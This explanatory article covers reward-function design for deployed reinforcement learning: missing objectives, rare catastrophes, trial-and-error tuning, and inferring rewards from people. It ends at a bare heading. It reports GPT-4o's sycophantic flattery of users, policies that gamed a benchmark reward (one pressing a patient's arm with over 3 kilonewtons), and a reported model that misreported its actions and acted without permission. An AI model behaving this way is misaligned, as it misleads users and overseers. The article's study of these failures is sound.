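# Specifying multi-objective reward functions for deployed reinforcement learning: separate objectives and rare catastrophes

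## What does a reward function do in a deployed system?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score, without anyone telling it which decision is right. The reward function is the rule that produces those numbers. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play games, control robots, choose advertisements and hold conversations, and in each case someone had to express the program's purpose as arithmetic.

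### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that makes decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At any moment the environment is in some state. For a robot that carries medicines and samples around a hospital, the state includes the robot's position, battery charge and load, and the people in the corridor. The agent picks an action, such as a turn or a speed. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number and may be negative. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Training changes the policy but not the reward function.

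An episode is one run from beginning to end: a game, a shift, a conversation with a chatbot. The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects over one episode. For an episode of $T$ steps,

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T .$$

Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example in which a reward of 1 that arrives after fifteen steps counts as 0.86 when $\gamma = 0.99$. If designers know the length of an episode in advance, as with a hospital shift, they can set $\gamma$ to 1 and add the rewards without discounting them.

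The same policy will earn different returns on different days, because a lift breaks down or a corridor fills with visitors. The expected return is the average over everything that could happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For a policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T \,\right],$$

and standard training looks for the policy that makes $J$ as large as possible. Some algorithms do this by estimating, for each state and action, how much return will follow, and then taking the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy directly, so that choices become more probable when good returns have followed them. The quantity they try to raise is the same.

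Computing $J$ discards two kinds of information. Within an episode, the return adds together everything the designer chose to score, so gains can cancel losses. The expectation then averages returns across episodes, so a policy that returns 80 on every shift has the same $J$ as one that returns 160 on half its shifts and 0 on the rest.

The idea that this is enough is called the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Murphy writes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". In practice, the more immediate difficulty is that a person has to write the reward function, and in the standard set-up nothing else directs training. Suppose a hospital wants quiet corridors at night. Quiet is then an objective, meaning one thing that people want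 from the system. If no component of the reward function rewards quiet, training will push the policy towards it only by accident, for instance because slow motors happen to use less energy.

### What changes outside research

Many of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning come from games and simulators. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe that these successes tend to occur when the agent can practise at length, in its real environment or a faithful simulator, and the problem does not change much afterwards. One of their examples is an agent that beat champion drivers at Gran Turismo, a highly realistic racing game. Its makers trained it entirely in simulation, where a crash does no damage, then fixed the policy and left the definition of the reward unchanged.

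Many deployed systems meet neither condition. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that a good simulator rarely exists. Some systems, such as the cooling plant of a data centre, are too complex to model properly. Others vary too much, such as a robot arm that must assemble arbitrary objects. The agent then has to learn from the real system. There is often only one copy of it, and it may be slow, with a single time step lasting anywhere from an hour to several months.

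An agent that learns on the real system also makes its mistakes there. It has to try an unfamiliar action to find out whether it is better, and each try affects somebody or something. Gazi and colleagues discuss phone apps that use reinforcement learning to decide when to prompt a person to be more active. A run of badly timed prompts may lead the person to delete the app, after which the agent can learn nothing more from them. Such an agent has to behave tolerably from the first day and cannot explore widely.

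Both difficulties affect the reward function itself as well as the policy. A designer with a simulator can write a reward, train on it overnight, and revise it if the result is poor. By contrast, *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes a recommendation service that has no clear test for whether a user is satisfied, and where the evidence is noisy and takes days or weeks to arrive. Its developers can compare candidate rewards against logged data, but they can validate a design only by deploying it, so a flaw in the reward may go unnoticed until after it has affected users.

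The designer of a deployed system must also decide whose wishes the reward should express. A researcher who writes a reward for a benchmark usually answers to nobody else about it, but a commercial deployment can affect several groups with different interests. For example, the delivery robot Moxi has gone into more than 25 US hospitals, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. Its makers present it as an assistant to nurses, who want more time for patients. The hospitals pay a recurring fee and presumably want deliveries in return. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* reports that the owner, Serve Robotics, expects $200,000 to $400,000 a year in revenue from each hospital, and that its chief executive told investors the acquisition would bring in more indoor navigation data. Patients on crutches use the same corridors as the robot but have no part in any of these arrangements.

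The reward function is seldom the only thing that governs a deployed system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that companies tend to give the learner one narrow component and keep the rest of the system in place. In Meta's ad-bidding system, for example, the learner only tunes the parameters of an existing bidding controller. The learner's narrow role and the guardrails and fallbacks around it limit the damage a badly written reward can do, but they offer less protection than they seem to. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that a system may have a watchdog controller that takes over when a policy breaks a safety limit, but they advise against relying on it.

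### The problem as Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester stated it

Three researchers at Google Brain and DeepMind presented the 2019 paper at a workshop on real-life reinforcement learning at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They argued that research on reinforcement learning relied on assumptions that real systems rarely satisfy, and they listed nine obstacles: learning from fixed logs that another controller produced; learning on the real system from few samples; states and actions with many continuous dimensions; safety constraints that the system should never or hardly ever break; environments that the agent observes only partly or that change over time; reward functions that are unspecified, multi-objective or sensitive to risk; operators who want explanations; the need to choose actions in real time; and delays in sensors, actuators or rewards.

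In a longer follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) turned the list of challenges into experiments. They released a set of simulated systems, from a pole balanced on a cart to a humanoid, with a setting for every challenge except explainability, and trained two leading algorithms on them. When they combined several challenges, the algorithms failed quickly even at mild settings. One experiment combines a task reward with a reward for respecting safety limits. A revised version of the paper appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* as *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2021).

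The sixth obstacle, the one about reward functions, has two parts, and the 2019 paper gives them a paragraph each.

Reinforcement learning uses one overall reward, but most systems have several costs that people want to keep low. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that in many cases the owners of a system "do not have a clear picture of what they want to optimize". The owners train an agent to improve one metric, a measured quantity that stands for an objective, and then discover others that they also need to maintain or improve. Much of the work of deployment therefore goes into formulating the reward.

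The second part concerns which users or systems the policy has to work for. The owners may want good performance on every task instance, "not just in expectation". A task instance is one particular user, robot, site or environment that the same policy has to handle. In the paper's examples, a factory algorithm must work on every robot, and a recommender system must work for every user. Average performance can be good even when one robot fails all day. The paper concludes from the two parts together that no single figure for cumulative reward can summarise the quality of a policy. An evaluation has to report several dimensions of behaviour, and how that behaviour varies across task instances, so that stakeholders can see the trade-offs and choose among them.

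The two problems are related because $J$ loses information in both, in the first by adding objectives together and in the second by averaging over cases. A remedy for one may not help with the other. For example, an owner could track speed, energy and safety separately and still see only the fleet's average for each.

The 2020 paper renames the challenge "multi-objective or poorly specified reward functions" and moves the emphasis from formulating the reward to deciding how to trade one objective off against another. Its discussion of the challenge omits the earlier paragraph about every task instance, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues keep the matching advice on evaluation, which is to analyse each group of users or robots separately and check whether rare catastrophic rewards have become less common. They also give examples to show that objectives often conflict. The operators of a robot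 arm may want good performance on the task along with speed, low energy use and little wear. A doctor choosing a treatment balances attacking the disease aggressively against the patient's reaction to the treatment. A recommender system has to raise engagement and revenue while holding down costs and keeping its suggestions diverse and fair.

Recent surveys suggest that the difficulty remains despite newer algorithms since 2019. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), which covers uses such as controlling particle accelerators, repeats the nine challenges and reports that its field faces most of them at once. It calls the reward function the most critical and most difficult design choice in any application. For language models, the objectives include helpfulness, harmlessness, conciseness and factual accuracy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that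 developers typically combine them in a fixed weighted sum, multiplying each reward component by a constant and adding the results.

### Two policies for a delivery robot

A constructed example makes both parts of the problem concrete. Its figures are invented and describe no actual product.

A hospital runs a fleet of delivery robots that all use the same policy. The reward function gives a robot 1 for each delivery and subtracts 1 for each unit of energy it uses. One shift is one episode. The engineers have two candidate policies, Fast and Careful. Fast takes the shortest routes at high speed. Careful slows down at corners and keeps away from crowded corridors.

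| | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries per shift | 100 | 88 |
| Energy units per shift | 20 | 10 |
| Return per shift | 80 | 78 |
| Serious collisions | 1 shift in 1,000 | 1 shift in 100,000 |

In a serious collision, a robot hits a person hard enough to injure them. This is a catastrophe, which here means a rare episode whose harm is far larger than the ordinary variation in return.

Training on this reward favours Fast because it earns 80 points a shift, while Careful earns 78, or 2.5 per cent less. Over 100,000 shifts, however, the hospital should expect about 100 serious collisions from Fast and one from Careful.

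The algorithm is working correctly, but the reward has terms only for deliveries and energy, not for collisions. An injury therefore changes the return only through side effects, such as the deliveries the robot misses while staff attend to the accident. These effects are too small to change which policy training selects. Even if a collision wiped out the whole shift, reducing that day's return from 80 to 0, Fast's average would fall only from 80 to 79.92.

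The 2-point margin also depends on letting one unit of energy cancel one delivery, a choice the engineers may have made without much thought. Fast makes 12 more deliveries than Careful and uses 10 more units of energy. If each unit canceled 1.2 deliveries, the two policies would tie at 76, and if it canceled any more, training would produce Careful for reasons unrelated to safety.

The figure of 80 is an average over robots, wards and times of day. If most of Fast's collisions happened on one ward, where the corridors are narrow and patients move slowly, the patients there would face a far higher risk than 1 shift in 1,000, but the fleet's expected return would be the same.

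## Why can owners often not say what they want optimised?

The hospital's engineers had only two reward components to combine, but still had to decide how many deliveries a unit of energy is worth. Most systems have more components. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what matters about a car journey: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. To write a reward function, a designer has to think of every item, find a way to measure it, and combine the measurements into a single number.

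### Objectives without a common unit

Measuring even one objective can be hard. If the reward for progress at each step is the share of the route the car has just covered, a complete trip adds up to 1. A policy that always stops exactly halfway then scores 0.5 on average, and so does one that completes half its trips and never sets out on the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer a taxi service that cancels half the time to one that always drops them halfway to work.

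Obeying the law is even harder to put a number on, because the penalties for breaking it include fines, hours spent with police and courts, and sometimes prison, and there is no agreed rate for converting one into another. Designers usually get round this with a weighted sum, but a sum may be the wrong form. It lets progress make up for a crash, which it shouldn't if a journey succeeds only when the car arrives and hits nothing.

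Money is one possible common unit. Government agencies already price small changes in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation set at $11.6 million for 2020. Knox and colleagues suggest building a driving reward this way, from what people would pay for each outcome, though they knew of nobody who had trained a self-driving car with such a reward. Prices would remove the arbitrary weights, but somebody would still have to decide whose willingness to pay counts.

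### Several owners, and requirements nobody mentions

Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, and the pedestrians and residents along the route all have a stake in a self-driving car. The weight each deserves may differ between manufacturers, and even for the same car in two regions with different driving habits. In the hospital, a nurse waiting for a sample and a patient trying to sleep could each clearly describe a good night's work, but their descriptions would not give the engineers a single reward function.

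Someone other than these parties often writes the reward. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) say that a domain expert who knows the task but not reinforcement learning usually works with an engineer, who has to turn the expert's preferences into a formula.

Some requirements never reach the engineer because everybody takes them for granted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects lawns and dirt paths, and her reward function covers both. The robot then meets lava, which Alice wants it to avoid. Because she never considered lava, her reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into it.

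Testing does not reveal that a reward leaves something out if the tests leave it out too. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) note in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that revising a reward until the agent behaves well guarantees good behaviour only in the training environment. The hospital's reward may omit collisions for the same reason that Alice's omits lava. Nobody would think to tell a human porter not to knock patients over, so perhaps nobody mentioned it to the engineers.

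### How designers choose a reward in practice

The hospital may struggle to tell which of two candidate reward functions is better. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a reward function matches its stakeholders' interests, and no written account of how practitioners judge reward functions. In their informal account, designers train a policy on each candidate, watch what it does, and think about which parts of the reward might explain any bad behaviour.

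They proposed eight checks to give designers firmer guidance. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw in the reward function, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of behaving as well as for outcomes |
| Preference order | It ranks two episodes the opposite way from a human consensus |
| Risk tolerance | It favours gambles that people would refuse |
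| Loopholes | Trained policies have a bad habit that the reward encourages |
| Missing objectives | An outcome people care about has no component |
| Redundant objectives | Two components measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward to improve an agent's results |
| Incomplete description | A publication omits details such as the discount factor or when an episode ends |

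The hospital's reward fails the check for missing objectives.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. The second and third checks, which compare a crash with a parked car, gave alarming results. Thirteen of the 19 publications used shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for behaviour that the designer expects to help, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Shaping speeds up learning when the real outcome comes only at the end of a long drive, but it can also change which policy is best. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Known techniques add shaping without changing the best policy, but they require the designer to write the true reward separately, and none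 of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping described doing this.

All eight teams that explained how they arrived at their reward had written a weighted sum, trained an agent, and adjusted the weights or components until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues accept this procedure when watching the agent teaches the designers something new about what they want. They object when designers redefine the task because one algorithm has trouble learning it.

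### What trial and error produces

The driving papers are a small sample from one field. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 per cent said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. It then tested reward functions designed this way in a deliberately simple world, where an agent on a small grid tries to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

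The first experiment tested whether a reward that works well in one set-up works well in another. Booth and colleagues took 5,196 reward functions, trained ten agents on each, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then repeated the training with a different discount factor or learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and compared the rankings. The agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one reward function, agents stayed fed for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 of 400,000 training steps under a discount factor of 0.8, and for 5,000 to 20,000 under 0.99.

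Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. In five of six comparisons between algorithms, the agreement was 0.13 or lower, and in the sixth it was 0.25. Nonsensical rewards cannot explain this, because human experts wrote all 107 rewards used in the test, and each reward described the task correctly in at least the easier layouts. When a designer concludes after some tuning that a reward "works", that may be true only for the algorithm and settings used.

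In the second experiment, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They knew exactly how the researchers would score the agent. Twenty-five wrote a reward that was correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 wrote one that was still correct when the two were in opposite corners, so 16 of the 30 failed to describe the task. Overfitting was also common. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

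Most of the invalid rewards arose because participants rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards, forgetting that the agent adds them up. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step, even though each number looks sensible on its own.

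This evidence comes from a single toy world, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on having a true metric to compare against, which the hospital does not have. But more than half of the participants failed when they only had to translate a clear objective into four numbers, and the task is harder for an owner who is also unsure of the objective.

### Scoring a reward before training on it

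If people find it hard to write numbers but easy to say which of two episodes is better, their judgements could serve as a test. Muslimani and colleagues built such a test in 2025, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of one episode. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by their returns, and the coefficient measures how far the rankings agree:

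$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs that only the reward ranks as equal, and $Y$ is the number that only the person ranks as equal. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

In the worked example, a reward gives a safe drive 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes otherwise averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The three outcomes and this policy make six pairs. The reward's ranking and the person's agree on five and disagree on one, so the coefficient, which is agreements minus disagreements divided by the number of pairs, is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67.

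The coefficient can be calculated without a correct reward to compare against, so it is usable where owners have only opinions. But it counts every pair equally, however much harm is at stake. With 148 pairs and no ties, a reward could rank the one pair that involves an injury the wrong way round and still score about 0.99.

Two small studies suggest that the coefficient helps. In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the food-and-water world. They picked the better one 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient, 93 per cent with it, and 95 per cent when they also saw a plot of the rankings. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own metric, so no real expert had to decide on one.

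Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave eleven practitioners a more realistic task, which was to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, using a human judge's preferences as a guide. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time when the practitioners had seen the coefficient, and 20 per cent when they had not. With six people in one group and five in the other, the size of that gap is very uncertain. Tuning was slow even with the coefficient, taking 44 adjustments on average, compared with 50 without it. The study also assumed the eight given features were enough to express the objective, so it could not test whether the coefficient helps people notice a missing feature.

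### Language models as reward designers

Language models can now do much of this tuning. A model takes a description of the task, writes several reward functions as code, receives the results of policies trained on them, and revises the code. *Eureka*, one of the best-known such systems, wrote eight reward functions for training a robot arm to press a button. All eight passed the initial check, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0 to 89 per cent.

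This example comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an October 2026 paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic. The paper introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs such systems under the same conditions. It compares six published methods and tests 30 design choices. Only four of the choices clearly helped, and all four were simple, such as giving the model a summary of the feedback. The researchers combined a few simple choices into two new methods, which outscored all six published ones.

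Of 67 policies trained on walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and all nine moved unnaturally. To check that the benchmark was at fault, the researchers hand-wrote policies that hopped backwards or rocked on the spot, and these scored about as well. In another task, a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

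Only two people rated the behaviour, and both had co-written the paper, so the ratings are weak evidence of how common such failures are. The force of 3 kilonewtons, however, was measured and does not depend on their opinion. The two raters agreed more closely on whether a policy had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) than on whether it had done so naturally (0.54), which suggests that even close colleagues can differ about how a robot should behave. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces part of the problem to task descriptions, which usually state the goal but omit much of how to reach it. A language model can search through rewards faster than an engineer, but it starts from the same incomplete description.

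### Can the reward be inferred from people instead?

Instead of owners writing down what they want, a program could infer it from what they do and choose. Inverse reinforcement learning was an early attempt at this. It takes demonstrations, a description of the environment, and an assumption about how the demonstrator makes decisions, and looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour.

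Many reward functions fit the same expert behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why. A function that gives everything the same reward makes all behaviour optimal, including the expert's. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant does not change which behaviour is optimal. Two reward functions with different priorities may also lead to the same actions in the environment where the expert worked. More data of the same kind does not help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes groups of reward functions that a given method cannot distinguish even with unlimited data.

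When several reward functions fit the same evidence, the ambiguity is often harmless because they all lead to the same policy. It matters when the robot goes somewhere new. If a nurse steers a delivery robot through empty corridors at night, her demonstrations fit equally well with a reward that penalises collisions with patients and one that ignores such collisions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that combining several kinds of evidence can narrow the range of possible rewards. In this example, some of that evidence has to involve patients.

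Learning from preferences asks less of people. They compare two trajectories and say which they prefer, and a program fits a reward function to the answers. The standard model supposes that people tend to prefer the trajectory with the higher return:

$$\Pr(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1} + e^{G_2}}$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns under the reward being fitted. This method has the best chance of catching an unstated requirement. A nurse who would never think to write "do not brush against patients" may reject a recording as soon as she sees it happen.

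However, she has to see a collision to judge it. Suppose staff compare 148 pairs of recorded shifts, all from the Fast policy, which has a serious collision in 1 shift in 1,000. There is about a 74 per cent chance that none of the 296 recordings contains one. The learned reward must also be able to represent what she saw. If it is a weighted sum of deliveries and energy, two shifts that match on both get the same return, even if a patient was hurt in one. A neural network that reads the raw data avoids this limit but may need far more comparisons. In a 2026 study by Muslimani and colleagues, reward networks were trained on about 5,700 pairs from each annotator. A simulated hopping robot trained with those networks earned a return of about 1,000, compared with 2,540 when trained on the environment's own reward.

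Inverse reward design, the method Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed for Alice's robot, starts from a reward that someone has already written and treats it as a clue. It needs that written reward, the environment the designer had in mind, and a set of possible true rewards. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they were thinking of. If $\tilde{w}$ stands for the written weights, $w$ for a candidate set of true weights, and $\tilde{\phi}$ for the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde{w}$ produces there, then

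$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top} \tilde{\phi}\right),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. The method turns this round with Bayes' rule to estimate how probable each candidate is. Alice's training map has no lava, so a reward that penalises lava explains her choice as well as one that does not. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava, and it plans for the worst case among the plausible rewards.

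In simulation, this robot mostly kept out of the lava, even when none of its sensor readings identified lava. It did less well when its reward depended on a classifier that had to label every patch as grass, dirt or target. The robot avoids lava because lava is unfamiliar, not because it has learned that lava is bad, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason. The method also fails if the set of possible rewards contains nothing close to the true one.

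None of these methods can supply an objective that nobody has shown, chosen or mentioned. Knox and colleagues also see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one, and they consider it unacceptable to trust a learned reward blindly where safety is at stake.

Later methods do more to draw out what designers already know. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each training environment, then inferred a common one. This took 51 per cent less time than writing one reward for all the environments, and the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible in new environments was 70 per cent smaller. The method requires the designer to know the true reward implicitly. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had the program search for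 environments where the current reward was likely to fail and show them to the designer during development. This improved the car's behaviour faster in a simplified driving task. Alice would need to see only one map with lava on it to notice the problem. But the program can show her such a map only if its set of environments includes one, and He and Dragan warn that a robot working in drastically different conditions from those in the set will still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

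## How do new metrics come to light after deployment?

A deployed policy meets situations that its designers never tested, which can reveal some of the objectives they left out, often because performance on them is getting worse. For example, a delivery robot has limited time in a shift. If the reward function rewards only deliveries and energy use, the robot learns to spend more of that time on deliveries and less on anything else that needs it, such as slowing at a corner or waiting for a patient to pass, even though nobody asked it to be less careful.

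### How rewarding some objectives uses up the others

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this effect mathematically. People value $L$ attributes of the world, and the reward covers only $J < L$ of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The agent raises its reward step by step, as far as the resource limit allows.

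Their example is a recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue $a$, the quality of users' engagement $q$, the diversity of the content $d$ and the well-being of the community $w$. The total value, or utility, is the sum of the four, and users' finite attention puts a limit on their squares:

$$U = a + q + d + w, \qquad a^2 + q^2 + d^2 + w^2 \le 100 .$$

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. The invented figures below show what happens, assuming the service starts with varied content and a contented community and no attribute can fall below zero.

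| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, but utility climbs to 20, the most that the limit allows, and then drops below its starting value. A designer who stopped watching halfway would conclude that the reward worked well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation followed the same course, and rewarding any other pair of attributes also ended in a loss.

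Diversity and well-being end at zero because, as long as any of either is left, the agent can give up a little of it and use the attention this frees to gain a little revenue. So if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must have reached its minimum.

The size of the loss depends on how low that minimum is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any level of utility, optimising a fixed, incomplete reward ends at or below that level if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. The proof assumes that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least $u$ is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which is usually true when each further unit of an attribute brings less benefit or uses more resources than the one before. The result holds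 whichever attributes the designers chose to reward and whichever algorithm they used.

The proof in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) assumes that the agent keeps optimising to the very end, that the reward never changes, and that the omitted attributes compete with the rewarded ones for the same resources. Real training usually stops earlier, and some objectives hardly compete at all. The review for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, raised the question of how far the results apply to current systems. One reviewer put the theorem more plainly, saying that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region.

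The model is still a useful guide to which omitted objectives matter most. They are the ones that compete with the rewarded objectives and can get much worse. In the hospital, quiet and safety both compete with speed, but a serious injury is much worse than a noisy corridor. However, the model leaves out chance, so it cannot represent how rare the collisions are.

### Why updating the reward helps

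Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let a person replace the reward at regular intervals. To decide which attributes to reward next, the person looks at how much utility a small amount of resources would buy if the agent spent it on each one. They call this the attribute's sensitivity:

$$\text{sensitivity of } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the level of attribute $i$ and $C$ measures the resources used. In the recommendation example, the sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designers were right to reward the first pair. Once all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1 and there is nothing more to gain. Past that point, diversity and well-being are worth more than what the agent gives them up for. The reward was a good one when the designers wrote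 it, and it became a bad one because the agent had done what it paid for.

If the reward covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any increase in reward also increases utility, as long as the world stays close to its current state. The owners can repeat this step, revising the reward each time the situation has changed. This guarantee holds only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the reward. An agent wasteful enough to destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue would do harm immediately, and the safest choice would be never to turn it on.

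Another option is to forbid the agent from changing anything the reward omits. Every gain in reward is then a real gain, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to protect many attributes that nobody has listed.

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts, which can never cover every eventuality, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) argue that designers of AI systems can learn from that work. The model makes revision easier than it is in practice, because the person in it sees the level of every attribute at each update and knows how much each one matters. Real owners see only what they measure or what somebody tells them, so they have to find out that something is missing before they can revise the reward.

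### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training language models from human feedback, quotes a reply in which the model called it "incredibly powerful" that a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet".

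OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a ChatGPT update made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, although nobody had removed that signal or decided that honesty mattered less.

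OpenAI describes this as an early assessment, and its account does not separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. Its account of the launch decision is firmer because it concerns what the staff knew and did. The standard tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the responses of a small group of users given the new version with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the good results, and it decided to launch.

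The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the new reward signal also came from thumbs ratings. If people like flattery when they first see it, that bias raises both the reward and the test result. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

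OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had no sycophancy metric that could influence the launch. After two days of watching early use and reading feedback, it concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

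OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. In September 2026 it cancelled a release over problems of this kind. Pearl (2026), drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model had become less lazy but worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before acting. OpenAI was still working on sycophancy in October 2026, when the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that the company was putting more effort into getting ChatGPT to disagree with users when they are wrong.

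Users revealed another missing metric a few months after the rollback. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, and users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying users within about a day (Lambert, *Lecture 13*). Some people had become attached to GPT-4o. Testing the quality of individual answers would not have shown this attachment, because users objected to losing the model itself.

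### A reward for goblins

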